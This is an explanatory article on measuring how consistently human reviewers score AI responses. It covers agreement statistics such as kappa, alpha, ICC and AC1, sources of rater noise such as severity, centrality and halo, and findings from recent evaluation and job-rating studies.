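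If every reviewer scores every system, a harsh reviewer lowers all the systems' averages equally, so the consistency figure is the right one for comparing them. A team needs the absolute figure if different reviewers score different systems, or if a response has to reach a fixed pass mark.

Real studies show the same effect. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four reviewers each gave 449 scores for the stage of recognition a model had reached on a given day. One reviewer averaged 2.47, while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was between 0.91 and 0.95 for pairs of those three, but about 0.69 for pairs that included the higher scorer. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), a study of simulated consultations, reports absolute ICCs of 0.53 to 0.57 but correlations of roughly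 0.57 to 0.92 between pairs of reviewers. The reviewers ranked the consultations more similarly than they scored them. In the political study, by contrast, weighted kappa (0.60) was close to the rank correlation (0.64), which suggests that the two readers differed little in how high they scored overall.

A difference in how high reviewers score on average can even make alpha negative. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 responses to mental health prompts on eight criteria. One criterion was whether the response made clear the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this criterion, while another averaged 3.8. Alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low.

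However, alpha can be negative without any such reversal. If one reviewer gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any response above another. The absolute ICC for the same criterion was slightly positive (0.09), which also suggests that the psychiatrists differed mainly in how high they scored overall and did not rank the responses in opposite orders.

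### When almost everything passes

Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most responses, if nearly all the responses get the same score. In the table below, two reviewers give pass/fail verdicts on two batches of 100 responses. In each batch they disagree on ten responses, and each reviewer fails five that the other passes.

| | Balanced batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 90 |
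| Both fail | 45 | 0 |
| Disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the lopsided batch, each reviewer passes 95 responses. Two people who each passed 95% at random would both pass 90.25% of the responses and both fail 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance. The reviewers agree on 90%, slightly less than chance, so kappa is just below zero.

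Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. When the verdict is pass or fail, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passes. That is 50% in the balanced batch but only 9.5% in the lopsided one. AC2 extends AC1 to ordinal scales by giving partial credit for near misses. Researchers often report one of these when kappa looks implausibly low. For instance, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports agreement of 0.41 by kappa and 0.85 by AC1 on a question that reviewers answered yes to only 11.8% of the time.

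Which figure is more suitable depends on the reviewers' job. If the job is to find the bad responses, the pair in the lopsided batch failed at it, because they did not agree on a single failure. Their near-zero kappa reflects that fairly, while their AC1 is higher than that of the pair in the balanced batch. If the job is to estimate the pass rate, both reviewers arrive at 95%, and the low kappa is not a concern. A team can avoid much of the confusion by reporting agreement on failures separately. Of the responses that one reviewer failed, the other also failed 45 out of 50 in the balanced batch and none out of five in the lopsided batch.

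In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts with doctorates in tax law rated a language model's summaries of 28 legal issues from Italian tax court judgments. On form, they gave the same score to 22 of the 28 summaries and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11, while AC2 was 0.98. Their average scores imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two others a 4, and all the remaining scores were 5s, which explains the low kappa. The experts agreed that the summaries were well written, but their scores provide no evidence that they could agree on which ones were slightly worse.

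*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, September 2026) tests whether language models can run the ticket machines of six metro systems. To check the benchmark's automated scoring, Hendriks and a second reviewer each scored 100 responses as 0, 1 or 2. The second reviewer gave the top score to 89 responses and Hendriks to 78. They gave the same score to 76 responses, with a weighted kappa of 0.25 and an AC2 of 0.89. A random sample would probably have had an even larger share of top scores, because Hendriks deliberately included extra responses that the automated scorer had marked down.

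Hendriks attributes the low kappas involving the second reviewer to the skew, but the counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. For 76 of the scores to match exactly, the second reviewer must have given full marks to at least 13 of the 22 responses that Hendriks had marked down, so the two disagreed substantially about which responses had faults. AC2 was 0.89 both for this pair and for Hendriks and the automated scorer, although the latter pair matched more often (82%) and had a weighted kappa of 0.53.

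### What recent studies found

Several other 2026 studies indicate how large disagreement is in practice. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a benchmark for which professional scriptwriters wrote hundreds of conversations. Five reviewers compared each model-generated turn with the scriptwriter's, without knowing which was which. They scored how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable reply.

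*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate English sentences into another language and back, and three professional linguists scored how much of the meaning survived. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) asked ten physicians to mark models' answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, or to abstain. Two radiologists assessed teaching materials for *MedTutor* (2026), and three reviewers scored a chatbot's answers about university policies for *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026).

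| Study | What reviewers judged | Scale | Reviewers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subasic and colleagues | Chat turns, on three criteria | 5, 3 and 2 points | Five per turn | Average Cohen's kappa 0.33; all five agreed on about 25% |
| Burkert and colleagues | Meaning kept in 300 translations | 1 to 5 | Three linguists | Ordinal alpha 0.69; exact 51%; within one 79% |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Political lean of 95 passages | −2 to +2 | Two readers | Weighted kappa 0.60; ordinal alpha 0.60; exact 62%; within one 89.5% |
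| Hendriks | 100 ticket machine responses | 0 to 2 | The author and one other | Weighted kappa 0.25; AC2 0.89; exact 76% |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Policy answers: support in the source text, and correctness | 0 to 2 | Three | Ordinal alpha 0.89 and 0.69 |
| Jafari and colleagues | 360 mental health responses, on eight criteria | 1 to 5 | Three psychiatrists | Absolute ICC 0.09 to 0.30; alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |
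| Philipp and colleagues | Correctness of answers to 200 medical questions | Correct, incorrect or abstain | Ten physicians | Average Cohen's kappa 0.61 |
| *MedTutor* | Radiology teaching materials | 1 to 5, merged into 3 | Two radiologists | Alpha 0.05 to 0.66 |
| *From Judgments to Issues* | 28 legal issues, on nine criteria | 1 to 5 | Two tax law experts | Exact 64 to 100%; within one 89 to 100%; AC2 0.93 to 1.00 |

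On the graded scales, two reviewers typically gave the same score to between half and three quarters of the responses, and they agreed more often where nearly every response got full marks. Most differences were of a single point, but the linguists in the M-GATE study were at least two points apart on 21% of their comparisons.

The psychiatrists have the lowest agreement figures in the table, despite their expertise, 90 minutes of practice together and detailed descriptions of every point on the scale. Reviewers can agree more closely on mental health material. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated emotional support from language models and reached weighted kappas of 0.80 on how far it soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it reframed the problem.

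### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table doesn't show that the linguists were more reliable than the reviewers of the chat turns, partly because the two studies used different statistics. The chat study's 0.33 is presumably an unweighted kappa, which gives no credit for a near miss, while the linguists' 0.69 comes from a statistic that does. In the political study, switching from unweighted to weighted kappa raised the figure from 0.44 to 0.60 for the same ratings.

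Every chance-corrected statistic also depends on how varied the responses are. Two reviewers who differ by one point on half of the responses get an alpha of 0.88 if the ratings are spread evenly over five points, but 0 if half the ratings are 4s and half are 5s. Burkert and colleagues picked equal numbers of translations from four bands of quality, although most translations in normal use score near the top. They call this a more stringent test of agreement than ordinary scoring. It probably is for exact agreement, because mediocre translations are harder to score than perfect ones, but the wider spread tends to raise alpha. The physicians also marked a varied set, from five models that got between 18% and 66% of the answers right.

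The reviewers also worked under different conditions. The physicians did no practice ratings together, but they could see a reference answer for every question. The tax law experts wrote their guidelines together and went through 20 other judgments before they began. For *MedTutor*, the researchers reduced the five-point scale to three points before calculating alpha, so a 4 and a 5 counted as full agreement.

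Many of the samples are also small. Weighted kappa is 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.74) in the political study and 0.25 (0.02 to 0.46) for the two human reviewers in *MetroLLM-Bench*, but the intervals overlap slightly.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the reviewers and conditions stay the same. The two radiologists had an alpha of 0.66 on summaries of textbooks, 0.49 on the relevance of research papers and 0.05 on the quality of multiple-choice questions. The ten physicians agreed fairly well about whether answers were correct but had an alpha of 0.21 on question difficulty. Reviewers seem to agree most when they can check a response against something definite, as with correctness in Bologna and colleagues' study. However, the spread of scores can affect these comparisons too.

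### How much agreement is enough?

Many papers describe their agreement figures in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper about a collection of labelled legal texts, reproduces the scale, which calls a kappa up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Other authorities use different cutoffs. Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. Cicchetti's guidelines for the ICC call 0.40 to 0.59 "fair", 0.60 to 0.74 "good" and 0.75 or above "excellent". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites a kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement, but adds in a footnote that many texts require 0.80.

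A value of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" as a kappa, "good" as an ICC and inadequate as an alpha. This inconsistency is hard to defend, because the three statistics can be almost identical for the same scores, as they were for the lenient and harsh reviewers. The labels are also easy to misapply. Subasic and colleagues call their value of 0.33 "moderate", although it is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

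A more basic objection is that no fixed cut-off can account for skew and spread. On Landis and Koch's scale, the tax law experts' agreement on the form of the summaries was worse than "slight", although they never differed by more than a point. The lenient and harsh reviewers would have "substantial" agreement on weighted kappa, although they never gave the same score. James notes that critics such as Wong and colleagues (2021) consider fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks and would rather compare a result with what a repeat of the same exercise produces.

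The agreement needed also depends on how an organisation will use the scores. A two-point gap on a fifth of the translations may be tolerable when scores are averaged over hundreds of translations, but it is a serious problem if one linguist's score decides whether a translation goes to a customer. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.57 for single grades, which Krippendorff would reject, and an ICC of 0.80 for the average of several reviewers' grades, which another set of guidelines calls "good".

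For two reviewers, the most useful thing to publish is a table showing how many responses received each pair of scores. Readers can calculate all of these statistics from it and see whether the disagreements come from one harsh reviewer, a few very different scores or many small differences.

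## Why do reviewers give the same response different scores?

When one reviewer gives a chatbot's answer a 2 and another gives it a 4, the lower scorer may be harsher in general, may particularly dislike the fault in this answer, may have read the rubric differently, or may know something the other doesn't. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The cause matters because an analyst can adjust for general harshness, but an ambiguous rubric needs rewriting, and a real difference of opinion may be what the organisation wanted to find out.

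### Level noise and pattern noise

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean undesirable variation in judgments. As the blog post *Noisy Decisions* (2021) summarises, they divide it into level noise, which is variation in how high different people judge on average, and pattern noise, which is variation in how people respond to particular cases. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes some judges' harsher sentencing across bank robberies as level noise, and underwriters' different prices for one specific insurance policy as pattern noise.

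In a made-up example of how to separate the two, Asha, Ben and Carol each score the same four chatbot answers from 1 to 5.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Reviewer's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Carol | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer's mean | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

On average, Asha scores a point above the overall mean of 3, and Carol scores a point below it. These differences are level noise. If these were the only differences, each score would equal the answer's mean plus the reviewer's average difference from 3. That rule predicts all of Asha's scores exactly, but it predicts a 2 from Carol for answer 3, and she gave it a 1. The differences between actual and predicted scores, two for Carol and two for Ben, are pattern noise.

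The squares of the two kinds of noise add up:

$$\text{total noise}^2=\text{level noise}^2+\text{pattern noise}^2$$

Here the average squared distance between a score and the answer's mean score is 1.0. Level noise makes up 0.67 of this and pattern noise makes up 0.33. Some of the pattern noise may be occasion noise, which is day-to-day variation in one person's judgments of the same case. The reviewers would have to score the same answers again to find out.

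Calling all of this "noise" assumes it is unwanted. That is reasonable for Asha's generosity, but less so for Carol's 1, because she may have spotted a mistake in answer 3 that the others missed.

### Severity, centrality and halo

Severity is the simplest source of level noise. Centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale, is harder to notice. Suppose most reviewers would score five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a cautious reviewer scores them 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Both averages are 3, so checking for severity would not reveal the problem. But the worst answer gains a point and the best loses one, which helps weak systems and hurts strong ones. The three middle answers also get the same score, so adjusting the scores later cannot recover their order.

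A reviewer can also give nearly every response the same score outside the middle of the scale. In Jafari and colleagues' study, a psychiatrist gave nearly every response a 2 on one criterion. Reviewers may also choose middle scores because a 3 is safe when they can't judge an answer.

Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences their scores for separate criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike complained in 1920 that raters in one organisation could not judge a person's different qualities independently. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found something similar in two sets of supervisors' ratings of employees, reported in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. The separate qualities explained only 1 to 11% of the variation in scores, while the employee's general performance explained more than 27% and effects connected with the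 rater explained more than 49%.

Halo would produce these figures, but so would a workforce in which people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. An analyst can look for halo if two reviewers, such as Asha and Ben, have scored the same responses on the same criteria. If clear responses really tend to be accurate, Asha's clarity scores should predict Ben's accuracy scores nearly as well as they predict her own. If they predict her own far better, one impression has probably influenced both of her scores. Asha and Ben also disagree for other reasons, so only a large gap suggests halo.

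### How a change of reviewers hid an improvement

The company micro1 recruits people for AI training and other remote work, and its AI agent Zara interviews applicants by video. The working paper *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed human scores for 2,611 recordings of real interviews held between March and August 2026. The recordings came in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight.

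The reviewers' rubric had nine parts: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency (delays before the agent speaks), speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and interview outcome. Each part contained several checks, and its score was the share of checks passed. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index. Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session.

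Reviewer A scored some of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all from one batch. The reviewers divided each batch between them, so the comparison of A's and B's scores uses different interviews from the same fortnight.

| Measure | B's scores compared with A's, within the same batches |
|---|---|
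| Nine-part index | 0.79 standard deviations lower |
| Latency | 1.40 standard deviations lower |
| Conversation structure | 0.13 standard deviations lower |
| Critical failures | Flagged 2.2 percentage points less often |
| Overall impression | 0.09 standard deviations higher, which could be chance |

The date of the batch explained 1.4% of the variation in the index, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. The 1.4% covers only changes in the average from one batch to the next, so the comparison doesn't show that reviewers mattered ten times as much as quality. The unexplained 83.8% combines real differences between interviews with inconsistent scoring, and nobody can separate these when each recording has only one score.

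The gap between A and B was still large enough to hide a trend. B scored 43% of the 10 August batch, which lowered the batch's average by 0.34 standard deviations (0.43 × 0.79) compared with a batch that A had scored alone. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13, while the adjusted index rose by 0.48. From March to August, the raw average was almost flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted index rose by 0.102 a month. A's unadjusted scores alone rose by 0.124 a month.

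These results depend on several assumptions:

- Neither reviewer systematically received harder interviews. B scored lower in all nine batches that the two shared, by between 0.53 and 0.90 standard deviations, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, but a rule that sent B the harder cases could have produced the same gap.
- The gap between reviewers stayed the same. It varied more than chance would predict, although without a trend, so the adjustment is only approximate for any one batch.
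- The reviewers' standards did not drift together. If both became more generous over the summer, the agent would appear to improve. Using A's scores alone does not rule this out.
- The interviews stayed comparable. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August.

Support tickets provide a partial check that is independent of the ratings. Between May and September, the number of tickets about interviews grew, but more slowly than the number of interviews and the number of tickets about technical issues. The ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month.

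Esposito also has ties to the company. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's staff profile, *Professor Mark Esposito*, lists Esposito as micro1's chief economist, and micro1's product page for Zara includes Esposito's praise for the interview. The working paper has no statement of affiliations or interests. This calls for some caution about the finding that Zara improved, which is good news for micro1. It matters less for the gap between the reviewers, which doesn't make the company look better.

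Zhang and Esposito suggest that a reviewer's severity affects judgments of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, much more than records of events, such as whether the video froze. The two reviewers agreed closely on freezes and synchronisation, but 99% of recordings got full marks for freezes and 96% for synchronisation, so there was little to disagree about. Only 55% got full marks for latency. The high marks can't fully explain the agreement, because the reviewers differed on speech pacing even though 98% of recordings got full marks for it. The suggestion is probably right, but these data are a weak test of it.

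B took more marks off for delays than the other reviewer but flagged fewer critical failures, mostly in the May and June batches, so it is misleading to call B "the stricter reviewer" without saying on what. From July onwards, the rates at which the two flagged critical failures differed by less than a percentage point. A single correction for B's severity would have made B's scores too high on the parts of the rubric where the two already agreed, so Zhang and Esposito recommend estimating severity separately for each part.

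The same project also had a case that looks like the opposite of halo. From mid-May, the average overall impression score for a test version of the agent fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 in the worst weeks, while the nine-part index hardly moved. Almost all of these scores came from one reviewer. Breaking criteria into small factual checks may protect them from halo, but in this case the checks evidently did not cover something the reviewer disliked.

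### Different scores, similar rankings

A second study from October 2026 had all its reviewers score the same material. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 three-person teams to design products by combining everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. They randomly assigned teams to have access to a language model only while searching for ideas (early access), only while selecting and developing them (late access), throughout, or not at all. Two industry experts and two doctoral researchers then scored almost 400 proposals for creativity, mainly on seven-point scales, without knowing which team had written each one.

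The table gives each reviewer's average score and the effects of AI access according to that reviewer alone. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Reviewer | Average score | Early access compared with no AI | Early access compared with late access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher industry expert | 3.05 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Harsher doctoral researcher | 4.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| More lenient doctoral researcher | 5.10 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
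| More lenient industry expert | 5.36 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The reviewers' scores for the teams correlated at between 0.35 and 0.55, even though their averages differed by up to 2.3 points and Krippendorff's alpha for the proposals was 0.03, which would normally suggest that the scores were worthless. The two industry experts had similar views about which teams did better, with a correlation of 0.53, the second highest of the six pairs. But they were the furthest apart in severity, with very different ideas of what deserved a 5.

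Alpha was so low because its estimate of chance disagreement comes from everyone's scores pooled together. Two scores of the same proposal always come from different reviewers, so the difference between them includes the full gap in the reviewers' severity. About a quarter of the pairs drawn at random from the pool come from a single reviewer and have no such gap. Differences in severity therefore add more to observed disagreement than to chance disagreement, and here this almost cancelled the effect of the reviewers' shared sense of quality.

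Huang and colleagues also estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. After allowing for the type of AI access and the design task, differences in reviewers' severity (level noise) accounted for about 54% of the variation, and real differences between teams and proposals accounted for about 15%. The remaining 31% was pattern noise and other inconsistency. Removing the differences in severity would roughly double the share that reflects real differences, to 32%. The 54% is a rough estimate because there were only four reviewers, but level noise was clearly the biggest problem in these scores.

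Differences in how harshly reviewers scored overall cancelled out of the comparison between types of access, because every reviewer scored every team. Pattern noise did not cancel in the same way. All four reviewers preferred the teams with early access to those with late access, but one of the doctoral researchers saw hardly any benefit from early access compared with no AI. The benefit was 0.78 points on the industry experts' scores and 0.20 points on the doctoral researchers' scores, and the smaller figure could have been chance. If Huang and colleagues had hired only doctoral researchers, they might have concluded that AI had no detectable effect on the quality of the proposals.

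### Unclear rubrics

An unclear rubric can produce score differences that look like differences in severity. If the instructions for latency don't say how long a pause is too long, one reviewer may allow three seconds and another only one. If each applies their own limit consistently, their scores will show a steady gap like the one between reviewers A and B. Specifying the limit in seconds would probably fix the problem, whereas training the reviewers to be less harsh or less lenient in general wouldn't address its cause.

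Sometimes the rubric doesn't specify what reviewers should score. Two of the submissions in *Too Late to Prune* had sections numbered 1, 2 and 3, and some reviewers treated these as separate proposals while others didn't. Huang and colleagues could check that this made no difference to their results because few submissions were affected. In a study of long chatbot conversations, the same problem might affect too many conversations for such a check.

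A written standard also makes the remaining disagreement easier to interpret. *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart* (2024), a commentary on job ratings, recommends training raters on well-developed standards before relying on agreement statistics, so that researchers have a better idea of why agreement is high or low.

### Missing knowledge and differences of value

Two people can also read a clear rubric the same way and still disagree because they know different things or care about different things. Judgments of harm involve both knowledge and values.

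*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied how different groups of people use a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). In its first dataset, people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity rated AI-generated images. Trained experts had separately marked the images as safe or unsafe, following written guidelines.

Mishra and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, measured two aspects of a group's ratings. One is whether each step up the scale means more harm. For every point, they calculated the share of images with that score that the experts had called unsafe:

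$$\text{Precision}(s)=P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{score}=s)$$

A group does well if this share keeps rising from 0 to 4, and loses credit wherever it falls. The other aspect is how well the group separates safe from unsafe images, which is roughly the chance that a random unsafe image gets a higher score than a random safe one. A group can do well on the second aspect and badly on the first, for instance if it gives safe images 0 and scatters unsafe ones from 1 to 4 regardless of how bad they are.

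The East Asian and Latinx groups did worst on the steps between scores when measured against the experts, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that the experts called unsafe did not rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3. When Mishra and colleagues instead compared each group's ratings with those of everyone outside the group, the Black groups did worst on both measures.

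Which group looked least responsive to harm depended on whose judgment was the standard. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may overlook harms that historically marginalised groups notice, and that the experts' guidelines may have covered those harms. This is plausible, but the ratings alone aren't enough to confirm it. Mishra and colleagues advise researchers to look at the images behind such a gap, and not to use the measures to exclude groups.

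Their second dataset, 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, shows how easily people can mistake a lack of knowledge for a difference in values. Groups for whom religion was important followed the crowd's judgment less closely as scores rose, and groups aged 18 to 24 followed it most closely overall. The age result may reflect knowledge rather than values, since some older raters may not have recognised an insult. Kumar and colleagues, who collected the ratings, had pointed out that the comments came from websites popular with young people, who may be the most familiar with the slang and styles of attack.

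A team can often separate these causes by giving reviewers the missing information and asking them to score again. If the scores converge once reviewers know what a slang term means, the disagreement came from a gap in knowledge. If the scores converge once the team clarifies whether the rubric counts slurs in quotations, the disagreement came from an unclear rubric. If reviewers agree on the facts and the rule but still give different scores, they probably have different values.

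### The evidence from job ratings

Researchers who study job performance have argued for decades about whether differences between raters are errors. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two datasets covering about 4,500 managers, each rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves.

| Source of variation in the ratings | First dataset | Second dataset |
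|---|---|---|
| The rater's own tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The rater's own tendencies include everything that one person's scores share with each other but not with other people's scores, such as severity, halo and a particular liking for the manager being rated. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony, who co-wrote *Noise*, similarly said that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance and called the other three quarters noise.

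Supervisors' ratings may be somewhat more reliable than this suggests. Jackson and colleagues report that a 1996 meta-analysis of 40 studies put the reliability of a single supervisor's overall rating at 0.52, which became the standard figure in the field. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, covers 132 samples and uses a method that stops the largest studies from dominating the result. Its estimate for non-managerial jobs is 0.68. Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers use figures for the specific job instead of one overall average.

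In all these figures, differences between raters count as error. The psychologists Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon objected in 2000 that there was no clear justification for this. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the objection with an employee who has two supervisors. One sees the employee mainly with clients and the other mainly managing deliveries. If the employee is charming with clients and careless with schedules, the supervisors should give different ratings, and both can be right. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues similarly that bosses, peers and subordinates have different and perhaps equally valid perspectives.

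The objection could change the figures a lot. If a quarter of the rater effects in Scullen and colleagues' first dataset reflected something true about the manager, the share of variation that reflects performance would rise from 21% to about 37%. Nobody knows the right fraction, because studies of job ratings rarely record which situations each rater saw. Jackson and colleagues tried a range of fractions, using evidence from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do standard exercises. They found that even a moderate fraction raised reliability substantially. They also reject counting all rater effects as true performance, because trained assessors still make known mistakes in standardised conditions.

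Evidence from health care, occupational safety and similar fields suggests that raters disagree partly because they see different things. In these fields, two raters typically watch the same person at the same time and in the same setting, and Jackson and colleagues cite provisional reliability estimates of around 0.8. Clearer criteria may also explain part of the higher reliability, since it is easier to judge whether a nurse followed a safety procedure than whether a manager showed leadership.

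This makes the objection weaker for most ratings of AI responses, because reviewers usually read the same text under the same rubric. When they do, their disagreement can't come from having seen different behavior. But they can still pay attention to different parts of an answer and bring different knowledge and values to it, so some of their disagreement may be as legitimate as the two supervisors'.

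### When disagreement is an error

Whether a difference between reviewers is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure.

| Source of disagreement | When it is an error | When it is information |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Different reviewers scored different systems or different months | The organisation has not yet decided how strict to be |
| Centrality | The responses really did differ in quality | The reviewers had no way to tell the responses apart |
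| Halo | The separate scores should show what went wrong | Hardly ever, because one overall score records the impression more honestly |
| Reaction to one response | The reviewer misread it or applied a private rule | The reviewer noticed a fault that others missed |
| Unclear rubric | The scores go into a comparison between systems | The team is still testing the rubric |
| Missing knowledge | The criterion is accuracy | The criterion is clarity, and the intended users lack the same knowledge |
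| Difference of values | A written policy already settles the question | The organisation wants to know how different people will react |

When reviewers disagree about accuracy, at least one of them is almost always wrong, but the majority isn't always right. If Carol gave answer 3 a 1 because it stated the wrong tax deadline, and the other two reviewers gave it a 4, her score is the most valuable of the three, and averaging the scores hides the mistake. Checking the deadline would be more useful than analyzing the scores statistically.

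When reviewers score tone or offensiveness, there may be no fact to check, and an average can hide who objected. A reply that gets a 5 from 80% of reviewers and a 1 from the other 20% has a mean of 4.2, and so does a reply that gets a 4 from 80% and a 5 from the rest. If the 1s come mostly from one religious or ethnic group, a public service would want to know that before choosing between the two replies. It can find out only if it recorded who the reviewers were and kept their individual scores.

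## How steady is one reviewer, and what shifts the score?

A reviewer who gives a chatbot's answer a 4 in March may give the same answer a 3 in May. Intra-reviewer reliability is how closely one person's scores match when they score the same responses again. It matters most when an organisation relies on a single reviewer, because there are no other reviewers' scores to compare against.

### Testing a reviewer with hidden repeats

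The usual test is to give the reviewer some of the same responses again, unannounced, in later batches and in a new order. The team then compares the two sets of scores with the same statistics it would use for two reviewers. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) points out that reviewers are least certain about middling responses, so the repeats should include plenty of them.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose a reviewer rescores 20 answers and gives 12 the same score, seven a point less and one a point more. Exact agreement is 60%, but the average has fallen by 0.3, which suggests the reviewer has become harsher. If four scores had risen by a point and four had fallen by a point, agreement would still be 60%, but the average would be unchanged.

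The team also has to choose how long to wait before repeating an item, because reviewers may remember their first score if the delay is too short. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier studies that compared delays, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the delay grew. Repeats within one session therefore probably make reviewers look steadier than they are over a whole project.

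Few researchers test whether a reviewer rates the same item the same way twice. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported such a test. Many of the other papers had no use for one, so the count overstates how often researchers neglect it. Of those 56, more than a quarter did not give enough information to work out the delay between ratings, and most of the rest repeated items within the same session. When Harvey and colleagues asked about the practice, one interviewee replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

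Cost is one reason not to have reviewers rate the same items twice. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, adds that the extra work can tire reviewers and make them relax their standards. For side-by-side comparisons, Amidei proposes a check that needs no repeats. If a reviewer prefers reply A to B and B to C but prefers C to A, the three choices are inconsistent. The check doesn't work for scores on a scale, and it is less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, because a reviewer may reasonably prefer A to B for its grammar and C to A for its tone.

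### How steady are reviewers in practice?

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test, in which sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then did the same again two weeks later. Each task offered two or three possible labels.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Whether it is positive, negative or objective | 69.2% | 63.6% |
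| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

In a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed their own labels about 26% of the time and disagreed with one another about 33% of the time. If they had all shared the same views and differed only through random inconsistency, the two figures would be equal. Inconsistency within individuals could therefore account for roughly three quarters of the disagreement between people. The share may well differ for easier material, because the study deliberately used texts that earlier reviewers had disagreed about. Fourteen of the 30 people who started the study dropped out.

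*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, late 2026) is closer to ordinary response ratings. Eight people scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. They scored overall similarity first, then similarity of meaning and of form a day later. In each round, each reviewer saw three of their pairs again, at least 12 items later and with left and right swapped. Reviewers repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never moved by more than a point.

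Qiu and colleagues call this high stability, but 24 repeats can't establish much. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 24 runs from about 47% to 82%. No score changed by two points, but the true rate of such changes could be as high as 14%. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because the 24 repeats came from only eight people. Three repeats per person are also far too few to measure an individual's consistency, since a reviewer who repeats a score only half the time has a one in eight chance of matching all three.

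The repeats are good evidence that these reviewers agreed with their own earlier scores more often than with each other's. Two different reviewers were within a point of each other on overall similarity 78% of the time. If reviewers had come within a point of their own earlier scores only that often, 24 out of 24 repeats doing so would be very unlikely.

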